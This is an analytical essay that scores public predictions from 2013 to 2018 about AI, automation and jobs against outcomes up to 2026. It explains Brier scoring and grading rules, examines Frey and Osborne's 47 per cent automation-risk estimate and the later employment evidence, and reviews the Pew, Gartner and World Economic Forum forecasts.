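# Predictions from the mid-2010s about AI, Jobs and Basic Income, Scored against What Happened

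## How a public prediction can be scored

Between about 2013 and 2018, researchers, company executives and journalists made widely repeated predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) and work. Many expected automation to cause mass unemployment, and some expected governments to respond with a basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test or work condition. Others argued over whether AI would become dangerous, and sceptics dismissed much of this as hype. By December 2026 many of the dates these people named had passed, so anyone can now check who was right. Checking is still difficult, mostly because of how people phrase predictions in public.

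The predictions contain three kinds of claim. A capability forecast is about what machines will be able to do, such as driving a lorry on a motorway with nobody aboard. An employment forecast is about how many people will have work, in one occupation or overall. A policy forecast is about what governments will enact. Arguments over AI danger are mostly about capability. Each kind needs its own evidence, and a capability forecast can come true while the employment forecast made with it fails.

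People often make predictions about automation that could mean several different things. "Robots will take half of all jobs" could mean that machines will be able to do half of present work, that half of present jobs will disappear while people find others, or that half of all workers will end up with nothing to do. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What the future of work will mean for jobs, skills, and wages* reproduces estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could in theory automate about half of the activities in paid work worldwide. By the same estimates, fewer than 5 per cent of occupations consist entirely of such activities, while in about 60 per cent of occupations they make up at least a third of the work. Changing "half of activities" to "half of occupations" therefore overstates the number of occupations that machines could take over completely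 at least tenfold. Even the correct figure describes only what machines could do, since whether employers buy them also depends on their cost and the state of the labour market.

A new capability can take a long time to affect jobs. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people keep mistaking the pace of research for the pace of adoption. He estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that software typically needs another twenty or more to spread. Technologies that reshaped economies, such as domestic electrification and container shipping, each took over fifty years of deployment at scale. Brooks chose these examples himself, and they don't settle whether AI will spread at the same pace. But even if AI spreads faster, passing a laboratory test and putting people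 out of work are separate events.

### Dates and definitions

A forecast's horizon is the date or period by which the forecaster says something will happen. Without one, a prediction that something will happen can never fail, because its author can always ask for more time. The forecast also needs a resolution, which means deciding, by a stated rule and source, whether the event happened. (Forecasting researchers use "resolution" in a second sense too. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a test of language models as forecasters, uses it for the skill of giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't. Here it always means settling the question.)

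Old forecasts are often hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and concluded that he could learn little of value. Some of the forecasts he looked at were clear. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can compare with a measurement. Another, from 1964, had automation advancing by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether that would include a chess computer, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else. Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to score if nobody kept the right numbers. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources later found for that figure disagreed substantially,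 and one of them started counting at 15.

Words can also change meaning before a forecast comes due. In January 2018 Brooks posted *My Dated Predictions*, a list of forecasts reaching to 2050 with an explicit date on each, partly in protest at pundits who bear "no responsibility for being right or wrong". He used "flying car" to mean a vehicle that could also drive anywhere an ordinary car can. Eight years later, he noted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that people now used the term for electric multi-rotor helicopters with no wheels. He also relaxed his definition of a driverless taxi to include services where a remote human can intervene, so the event he graded in 2026 is not quite the one he forecast in 2018. It is safer to score a forecast by its original meaning, since that is what the forecaster's audience understood.

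### Probabilities and the Brier score

Some forecasters state a probability instead of a yes or no. This makes it possible to test their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70 per cent should happen about 70 per cent of the time.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau reported an early test of this kind in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He sorted 85 rain forecasts by the probability the forecaster had given. The stated probabilities were related to how often it rained, but it rained no more than half the time in any group, even the one with forecasts of 80 per cent and above. The forecasters had some skill but were overconfident, and Brier suggested that they adjust their scale.

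The same paper introduced what people now call the Brier score. In its modern form, for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability stated for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his original numbers run from 0 to 2 and come out at double the modern ones.)

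Suppose a forecaster gives 90 per cent to each of ten events, and five of them happen. Each event that happens adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$, and each event that doesn't adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The total is $5 \times 0.01 + 5 \times 0.81 = 4.10$, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.41. A forecaster who claims to know nothing and says 50 per cent every time does much better, with a lower score of 0.25 whatever happens, because the gap between forecast and outcome is always one half.

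Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game by "playing the system", and squaring the gap achieves this. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is $p$ but announces $q$, the score to expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$, so the best strategy is to announce one's real belief. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and reaches 0.25 at even odds, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

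A raw score therefore means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. Mühlbacher and Scoblic analysed AI forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from the public. The site's community scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, which a critic had described as near chance, but they pointed out that random guessing would score 0.33. In their simulations, the community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time even if its probabilities had been perfectly calibrated. Both work for Metaculus and so had a reason to defend it, but the formula above supports them, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect to score about 0.21 on events with a true probability of 30 per cent.

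The usual measure of a prediction's difficulty is the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Brier called it the climatological probability. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Someone who always forecast a long-run rain rate of 20 per cent would have scored 0.44, so the forecasts were clearly better than the base rate alone. Without such a comparison, a forecaster can build a record of successes by picking easy questions. Muehlhauser gives the example of predicting that the world's population will be larger than 5 billion in ten years.

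Hardly any of these scoring methods apply directly to predictions made in newspapers and on conference stages. Long-range forecasters often don't state their confidence, or they use words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different readers interpret as very different probabilities. They also have little reason to be more exact. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies he had seen did not check the forecasts later, and a speaker who says "65 per cent" probably gets less attention than one who says "will".

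If a prediction doesn't include a probability, a grader can mark it right or wrong but can't test its author's calibration. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but very badly calibrated if they were 90 per cent sure. A prediction that only says something "will" happen doesn't show how sure its author was. The main exception among the cases below is the 2016 survey of AI researchers, who did give probabilities.

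### The grading rule

A grader starts by briefly quoting the original claim and noting how press coverage differed from what its author said. For example, newspapers presented Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk as a forecast of job losses, but the two Oxford researchers later wrote in the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* that their study "wasn't even a prediction".

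The scorer next takes the prediction's deadline from the author's own words, using the later end if the author gave a range. The scorer then checks capability claims against test results and working products, employment claims against official labour statistics, and policy claims against laws and programmes in force. Finally, the scorer gives each component of the claim (capability, employment or policy, and date) one of six verdicts, based on how things stood in December 2026.

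| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | The event came as forecast |
| Too soon | The event came after the forecast date, or is plainly under way after it |
| Too late | The event came before the forecast date |
| Failed | The date passed, and the event neither came nor is plainly under way |
| Open | The horizon has not passed |
| Unscorable | The wording or the data do not allow a decision |

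A predicted date is "too soon" if the event happened after it and "too late" if the event happened before it. Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that by 2020 machines would translate business letters as well as professionals do, and that half of all translators would lose their work. If machines reached that standard in 2023 and the number of translators hardly changed, the capability claim was met but its date was too soon, and the employment claim failed. Marking the whole forecast "wrong" would hide that the forecaster understood the technology fairly well but the labour market badly.

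The same rule applies to sceptics. If someone said that machines would not do a thing before 2040 and they did it in 2026, the forecast is marked "too late". But "not before" forecasts have an advantage. In a scorecard for his 2018 list, Brooks explained that he marks a "no earlier than 2019" forecast as accurate if the event had not happened by the end of 2018. That is a fair reading of the words, but the forecast stays accurate even if the event takes another thirty years or never happens. His 2018 list also put people on Mars no earlier than 2032, a date he now considers wildly optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong". A correct "not before" forecast is informative mainly when other people at the time were promising the event sooner.

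He also graded seven forecasts dated 2026 to 2028 before those dates had arrived, reasoning that the outcome was already obvious. It may well have been, but under the rule above they would remain open, because a grader who can close questions early can also choose which ones to close.

Turning a loose statement into a checkable one takes judgement, which can be unfair. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, advise looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, without overstating an opponent's argument or understating a friend's. They also separate plain predictions from conditional ones, such as the claim that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. A conditional prediction can't be marked wrong merely because its condition has not been met.

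A prediction's score can depend heavily on who marks it. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and his co-authors broke these into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order, telling them to accept anything that had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 42 per cent were true or weakly true, 46 per cent were false or weakly false, and about 11 per cent were unclassifiable. An assessment that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Since both sets of graders were looking at the same decade, most of the gap must come from how they divided up the statements and how generously they read them. This is a good reason to show the wording and the data next to each verdict, so that readers can see where they disagree.

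### The choice of cases

The sample consists of eight predictions or groups of predictions from both alarmed and sceptical voices. Each circulated widely at the time and could be checked at least partly against evidence. Including both kinds of voices matters because selective examples can support almost any conclusion about forecasting. Muehlhauser noticed that writers list old forecasts that look prescient if they believe in long-range forecasting, and embarrassing failures if they don't.

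The eight cases were chosen for their fame, and moderate forecasts, such as a 2014 prediction that employment would change little, rarely become famous. The cases therefore probably include more extreme claims, and more failures, than a random sample of what experts said in those years. They are also less independent than they look. Coelli and Borland (2019) traced most of the headlines about losing nearly half of all jobs to a single study, so a hundred such articles may repeat one forecast.

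In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a striking signal predict them often and are occasionally right. Denrell and Fang derived this from a formal model and found results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* mentions a forecaster, Sohn, who ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before a celebrated success. A single bold prediction that came true between 2013 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the same person's next prediction will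 be right.

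## Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. This is the best-known number in the debate about automation. By August 2019 the paper had more than 4,100 citations on Google Scholar (Coelli and Borland, 2019), and researchers had used its scores to predict job losses in countries from Germany to Japan and South Africa. Coelli and Borland's paper, *Behind the headline number*, examined the method in detail and tested it.

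### How the method works

Economists at the time mostly thought that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had removed that limit. In their view, a computer with enough data could learn almost any task by finding patterns, unless the task required one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which covers negotiation, persuasion and care. They used these bottlenecks to give each occupation a score.

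Frey and Osborne started by labelling 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers from a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they looked through each occupation's entry in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what jobs involve. They gave the occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data was available, and a 0 otherwise. Coelli and Borland counted 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, loan officers and accountants. The 33 labelled 0 included surgeons, clergy, plumbers, waiters and housekeeping cleaners.

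Next, they described 702 occupations with nine O\*NET ratings that stand for the bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Most of these ratings measure the level of skill a job needs. For manual dexterity, a low level means screwing in a light bulb and a high level means performing open-heart surgery. O\*NET has 246 such characteristics, and Coelli and Borland found no detailed reason in the paper for choosing these nine.

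A statistical model then learned how the ratings relate to the labels. Write $x$ for an occupation's nine ratings. The model assumes a hidden quantity $f(x)$, the occupation's "automatability", and converts it into a probability:

$$P(\text{automatable} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

If $f$ is 0 the probability is 50 per cent, and if $f$ is 2 it is about 88 per cent. In ordinary logistic regression, $f$ is a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier instead, which does not fix the shape of $f$ in advance. It assumes only that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of $f$, and measures the similarity of two occupations with a formula such as

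$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ sets how widely $f$ can vary, and $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity between two occupations shrinks as their ratings move apart. An unlabelled occupation therefore scores near 1 if the labelled occupations most like it are mostly labelled 1, near 0 if they are mostly labelled 0, and near 0.5 if no similar occupation has a label.

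To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, predicted the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given a random pair of occupations, one labelled automatable and one not, the classifier gave the automatable one a higher score about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for logistic regression and 50 per cent for guessing. This is a good result, but it only shows that the nine ratings predict the workshop's labels. The check used no data on actual automation, so it can't show whether those labels were right.

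Finally, Frey and Osborne scored all 702 occupations, which together contained 138 million jobs in 2010. They classed occupations scoring at least 0.7 as high risk, and these held 47 per cent of the jobs. Another 19 per cent were at medium risk, and 33 per cent were in occupations scoring below 0.3.

### How much depends on the cut-off

Under this rule, a score of 0.70 puts every job in an occupation into the headline number and a score of 0.69 puts in none. Tyre repairers scored 0.70 and counted. Housekeeping cleaners scored 0.69 and did not, although there were nearly 900,000 of them. (The workshop had labelled the cleaners a 0, but the classifier treats labels as fallible and can move a score away from them.)

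Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of US employees in high-risk occupations at different cut-offs, using the original scores and two simpler models that they fitted to the same 70 labels.

| Cut-off | Original scores | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with non-linear terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
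| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

There is no reason in the method to set the threshold for high risk at 0.7. With a different threshold but the same labels and ratings, the paper could have reported that a third of jobs were at high risk, or nearly two-thirds.

The scores also cluster near 0 and 1, with few in between. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with a first wave of automation, then a "technological plateau", then a second wave once engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland think the clusters are much more likely to be a by-product of the method, because the logistic formula pushes scores towards the extremes and the labels from the workshop were split almost evenly between ones and zeros. If so, the clusters are not evidence that automation will come in two waves.

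### Problems with the labels

The 70 labels matter more than the statistics, because every score derives from them, and some are hard to defend. O\*NET's task list for accountants and auditors includes interviewing workers, advising management and designing accounting systems, yet the workshop decided that machines could do the whole job. The workshop was also told to assume plenty of data, which left out the work of gathering it, a real part of many occupations. It labelled thirteen managerial, professional or technical occupations as automatable, and in twelve of them gathering information is at least as important as in the average job. Coelli and Borland asked where the data would come from if not from these workers. They also suspected that experts in a technology tend to overrate its effects.

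If dexterity is a bottleneck to automation, jobs that need a lot of it should have low scores. But in Frey and Osborne's results, the high-risk occupations need more manual dexterity than the low-risk ones, with average ratings of 36 and 22. Roofers scored 0.90, although they work in the kind of irregular setting where Frey and Osborne expected robots to struggle. Coelli and Borland found no negative link between dexterity and the workshop's hand labels either, so the problem probably came from those labels and not the classifier.

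### What the authors claimed

In the paper's section on limitations, Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They said they had left out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer buys a machine. They considered only the jobs that existed in 2010 and did not forecast how the mix of occupations would change. They also pointed out that machines often take over some of a worker's tasks and free up time for other tasks, which their scores don't capture.

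Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne made stronger claims. In the introduction, they said they would argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". In the results section, they described high-scoring occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and in the conclusion they defined jobs at risk as those that "could be automated relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". A reader who skipped the limitations could easily mistake these passages for a forecast of job losses.

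Many people, including critics, treated the estimate as a forecast. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that has long argued against fears of automation, attacked the paper in *Oops* (2022) for estimating that 47 per cent of jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology over the next 20 years". Frey and Osborne's own university wasn't much more careful. In 2023 the Oxford Internet Institute opened its announcement *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets but is not likely* by recalling that the two had "predicted that 47% of jobs are at risk of automation".

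### The rival estimate of 9 per cent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected that employers automate tasks rather than whole occupations. Most high-risk occupations include much work that is hard to automate, and two people with the same job title may do different tasks. They therefore used PIAAC, an international survey that asks adults what they do at work. They estimated how the tasks American workers reported related to Frey and Osborne's scores, then used this relationship to score each worker separately. In a 2017 version of the work, they concluded that only 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk.

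Much of the gap between the estimates of 47 and 9 per cent may come from averaging across occupations. Coelli and Borland doubt the usual explanation, which is that looking at individual workers reveals how varied their jobs are. The survey data sort workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and cover a fixed list of tasks, so they blur real differences between occupations. Suppose a group contains five workers whose occupation scores 0.9 and five whose occupation scores 0.4. Detailed data put half of them above the 0.7 cut-off for high risk. If the data show only the group, all ten get about 0.65 and none counts as high risk.

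A task-based estimate from 2018, reported by Raphaela Hyee of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, falls in between. It put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk on average across countries, and 10 per cent in the United States. Because it also started from Frey and Osborne's data, distrust of the workshop's labels is a reason to doubt all of these estimates, including the lower ones.

### Testing the scores against employment

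A fairer test is whether occupations with high risk scores did worse than others. Coelli and Borland compared the scores with employment growth in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. Because Frey and Osborne had not tried to predict actual employment, Coelli and Borland set a low bar and asked only whether employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher scores.

Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent over the five years, against 10.9 per cent in the rest, but chance could explain a gap of that size (p = 0.15). The exact scores predicted employment growth better than the high-risk label did. Employment in occupations with a score of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than in those with a score of 0, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

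Most of that gap disappeared when Coelli and Borland added to their model an older classification, which sorts occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive. The remaining gap was 2.7 points and was not distinguishable from zero. Routine office and sales occupations had grown by only about 1 per cent, while the other three groups had grown by 11 or 12 per cent. The scores had put 81 per cent of routine office and sales employment at high risk, so they mostly repeated what the older classification already showed. Where the scores differed from that classification, some were badly wrong. Personal care aides, for example, were rated high risk, but their numbers nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

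ITIF extended the comparison to the end of 2021 and found that higher scores went with weaker employment growth, with a correlation of 0.26, though it gives little detail on how it calculated this figure. Squaring the correlation shows that the scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, compared with 2.4 per cent in Coelli and Borland's test. Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk list, grew by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell by 8.9 per cent.

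Results from other countries are similar, though the tests are less direct. Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020), a study for the EU's vocational training agency, used Irish data for 2013 to 2018. It placed the 70 hand-labelled occupations into broad groups and measured the change in each group's share of employment. The "fully automatable" groups shrank by 2 per cent on average, and almost 40 per cent of them grew. (The cover summary misreports this, stating that automatable occupations "saw an almost 40% increase".) A group can lose share while gaining workers, and the groups are so broad that sheet metal workers represent all metal and machinery trades. The Irish result is therefore weak evidence about any single occupation, but it is some evidence against a rapid collapse.

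In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021), Georgieff and Milanez studied 21 countries over roughly a decade and found that employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and by 18 per cent in low-risk jobs. The gap is much clearer than in the American tests, but it supports the 2013 ranking only indirectly because, as Ellen Marrison noted in a summary for the innovation-policy group SSTI, they used the OECD's own task-based scores. The OECD added in a policy brief that countries facing more automation risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards. One would expect the opposite if automation had been destroying jobs on a large scale.

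### The base rate for disappearing occupations

Michael Handel's 2022 study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of threatened work. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6 per cent for all jobs. The ten occupations that faced mainly the newer robots and AI grew by 13.9 per cent, while the other seventeen, which older software and the internet had also affected, grew by only 2.7 per cent. The older computing technology therefore seems to have affected employment more in that decade.

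This tests the examples that writers chose rather than the scores, and it begins five years before the 2013 paper. Handel also treats the 47 per cent as a forecast of job losses, which Frey and Osborne had said it was not. The most useful part of the study is its base rate for large job losses. Of 669 US occupations that Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, 81 lost more than 45 per cent of their jobs. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 per cent of all jobs in 1999. For 47 per cent of jobs to disappear, such losses would have to become more than ten times as common.

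Handel also shows how easy it is to blame automation for job losses it didn't cause. Telemarketing had one of the highest risk scores, 0.99, and lost about half its jobs between 2008 and 2018, but the Bureau's researchers attributed this mostly to caller ID and do-not-call registers.

Employment totals also don't show how many people were laid off. An occupation can shrink through retirements alone, and a growing one can still lay off many workers. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used monthly records from state unemployment insurance offices, which show unemployed people's previous occupations. The records run from 2010 to 2020, before chatbots became common. Individual measures of exposure, meaning how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what a technology can do, predicted unemployment poorly. Several measures together did much better,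 accounting for 18 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk beyond what education, skills, season and region already explained. So automation may well have put people out of work in ways that the employment studies missed, and any single set of scores, such as the one from 2013, would probably be a poor guide to who was affected.

### The test that includes generative AI

The most recent comparison covers 2019 to 2024. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, combines the 2013 scores with a newer measure, AI applicability. Researchers derived this measure from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, based on which work activities people used it for and how often it succeeded.

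| Risk group in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in employment, 2019–24 | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | 11 |
| Low | 16 | +8% | 8 |

The low-risk group did best, as the scores would suggest, but half of its occupations also shrank. The averages appear to give each occupation equal weight, however few people work in it. One outlier, a 131 per cent rise in the number of fashion models, lifts the high-risk average from about −6 to −3 per cent. The sample has only 70 occupations, from the two extremes of the Copilot list, and the period includes the pandemic. Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused any of these changes.

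The newer measure, AI applicability, did no better at identifying declining occupations. Employment grew by about 4 per cent in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell slightly in those where it was least useful. The two measures differ widely for roofers and writers. Roofers have a high risk score (0.90) and almost no AI applicability, while writers have a very low risk score (0.04) and one of the highest levels of AI applicability. Both occupations grew between 2019 and 2024, roofers by 5 per cent and writers by 4 per cent.

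A few occupations may have gone from growing to shrinking. In Handel's figures, the number of interpreters and translators grew by 49 per cent between 2008 and 2018, and the number of customer service representatives by 32 per cent. In the Chicago figures for 2019 to 2024, they fell by 9 and 7 per cent respectively. The two studies use different data series, and two occupations are weak evidence of a trend, but both jobs consist largely of handling language. Frey and Osborne scored both as medium risk in 2013.

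### How AI got past two of the bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne argued that creative work would be hard to automate because, although a computer could easily produce something new, it was difficult to state what people value clearly enough to put it into a program. To make a subtle joke, a computer would need knowledge comparable to a person's and some way of measuring subtlety. They explained the social bottleneck in a similar way. Chatbots failed to pass as human because people rely on a lot of common sense that is hard to articulate, and somebody would have to supply it to the chatbot.

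Both arguments assume that a person must first write the knowledge down. But developers train large language models to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing, and the models learn from this how jokes, apologies and sales pitches go, without anyone stating the rules. In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected this kind of learning, from patterns in large amounts of data, to work for nearly every other kind of task, and that general principle has held up better than their list of exceptions.

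Broady and colleagues collected evidence of the change. In a 2024 experiment, people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by humans. In a 2025 study, several language models averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56 per cent for people. These are short written exercises, and a high score doesn't mean that a machine can run a negotiation or look after a patient. But they are clearly the kind of task that Frey and Osborne counted as a barrier to automation.

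Progress on physical work has been slower to leave the laboratory. Broady and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a humanoid that recovers after dropping things, but both are demonstrations, not products that replace workers. So dexterity, which was not counted as a barrier in the 2013 scores, has so far remained more of a barrier to automation than the two bottlenecks that were.

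Sceptics also misjudged this. In 2022 ITIF conceded that a new AI program could "generate cool pictures" but pointed out, correctly, that it couldn't create a robot to lay carpet. Yet Frey and Osborne had expected creative work of this kind, such as making original pictures, to stay difficult for decades, so the program was better evidence of change than ITIF's joke implied.

### The authors' reappraisal in 2023

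Frey and Osborne returned to the subject ten years after the original paper, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). According to Fortune (2023), they asked whether they had underestimated the near-term effects of automation on employment. They concluded, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, that generative AI had widened the scope of automation further, but that in many jobs it would mainly make the work easier for people with fewer skills.

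Frey and Osborne now expected remote jobs to be easier to automate and in-person social skills to become more valuable. They thought firms would mostly keep a human involved, because AI systems would keep confidently stating false things, and that employers would be slower to use AI where mistakes are costly or irreversible. They still considered creative jobs less prone to automation, but saw a danger that easier production would bring more competition and lower pay. That October they published a post titled *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*.

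In 2013 Frey and Osborne asked whether a machine could do everything in a job. By 2023 they were asking who else could do the job with a machine's help, which means an occupation can keep all its workers while their pay falls. The early wage data are mixed. In Broady and colleagues' figures, average pay rose between 2019 and 2024 by 16 per cent for writers and 19 per cent for editors, less than the 22 per cent average for low-risk occupations, but it rose by 70 per cent for journalists. Generative AI was not in wide use for most of that period. The new claims, as summarised, also have no dates, so they will be harder to score than the old ones.

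### Verdicts

**Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by risk is scored as met, but weakly.** Because the ranking is a claim about order, it can be checked without waiting for a final date. In the American tests, occupations with higher risk scores did somewhat worse on average, but the relationship was weak, and a simple division into routine and non-routine work would have predicted outcomes better between 2013 and 2018. The low risk scores rested on a forecast that machines would lack creative and social skills for another decade or two. AI was doing many such tasks within about ten years, so that forecast is scored as "too late". It is still unclear whether people will keep the occupations built on those skills, as Frey and Osborne expected.

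**The forecast as the press read it is still open, but far off course.** The press took the estimate to mean that 47 per cent of American jobs would disappear within about twenty years, a reading that Frey and Osborne disclaimed. At a steady pace, nearly a quarter of jobs would have gone by 2023, but US employment grew, as the next section describes. ITIF marked the forecast as failed in 2022, with eleven years still to run. Under the rule used here, it stays open until its end date, although it could now come true only through a collapse in employment with no precedent in the figures that Handel assembled.

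The prediction remains open until about September 2033, the later end of the "perhaps a decade or two" that Frey and Osborne gave in September 2013. By then, on their own reading, machines should be able to do all the work in occupations that held 47 per cent of US jobs in 2010. Even in 2033 this may be impossible to settle. Frey and Osborne wrote that one can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable only once someone has computerised it, "at some indeterminate point in the future". If employers still haven't automated an occupation in 2033, the machines may be unable to do the work, or nobody may have found automating it worth the money.

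## Forecasts of mass unemployment and net job losses by 2020 and 2025

Frey and Osborne declined to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take. Other forecasters in those years gave a number, a date or both, and most of their deadlines have passed. Their forecasts range from a few jobs in a thousand to half of all work, so some are much easier to refute than others.

### The forecasts and their deadlines

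*AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports how 1,896 technology experts answered when asked whether AI applications and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Yes was the answer of 48 per cent, and no of 52 per cent. Pew called this a canvass because respondents had opted in to an invitation, so the 48 per cent is a poor estimate of what experts in general believed. It isn't a probability either, since each person could only answer yes or no. John Markoff of the *New York Times* complained that the options left out the accurate answer, "too hard to predict".

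Both camps expected machines to take over many existing jobs, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Many of those who answered yes feared large numbers of unemployable people and a breakdown of social order. Those who answered no mostly expected new kinds of work to appear, as had happened after earlier inventions, but some had other reasons. Jari Arkko of the telecoms company Ericsson thought some of the technology would take a long time to deploy widely, and the media psychologist Pamela Rutledge thought machines couldn't do work that requires creativity or problem-solving. These capability forecasts could be wrong even if "no" was the right answer.

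Two months later Peter Sondergaard, head of research at the technology consultancy Gartner, told a conference in Florida that one job in three would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines by 2025". Barajas (2014), in *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025, Gartner says*, and Computerworld both reported the prediction, but it does not appear in Gartner's press release about the speech. In the release, Gartner (2014) forecast that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50 per cent fewer "business process workers" and would increase "digital jobs" by 500 per cent. It defined neither term, and the baseline for the 50 per cent cut is unclear.

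The one-in-three claim soon changed. Four months after the speech, Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015) gave it as a third of existing knowledge-worker jobs, a much smaller number. In late 2017 Gartner forecast that from 2020 AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. Horses for Sources, an industry-analysis site, mocked this as a complete reversal. Revising a forecast is good practice, but the 2014 claim needs its own grade because it was the one people repeated.

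The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (January 2016) produced the widely quoted forecast that 5 million jobs would be lost by 2020. The Forum asked senior personnel and strategy executives at 371 large companies, which together employed more than 13 million people, how they expected their staffing to change in each type of job. It then scaled up the answers using employment statistics for 15 economies. It forecast that 7.1 million jobs would be lost and 2.0 million gained between 2015 and 2020, a net loss of 5.1 million. About two-thirds of the expected losses were in office and administrative work.

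The forecast loss was 0.27 per cent of employment in the 15 economies, which had about 1.86 billion workers. The executives were answering about every kind of disruption they foresaw, including demographic and political change, so the figure was not an estimate for automation alone. Headlines nevertheless presented it as a catastrophe caused by robots.

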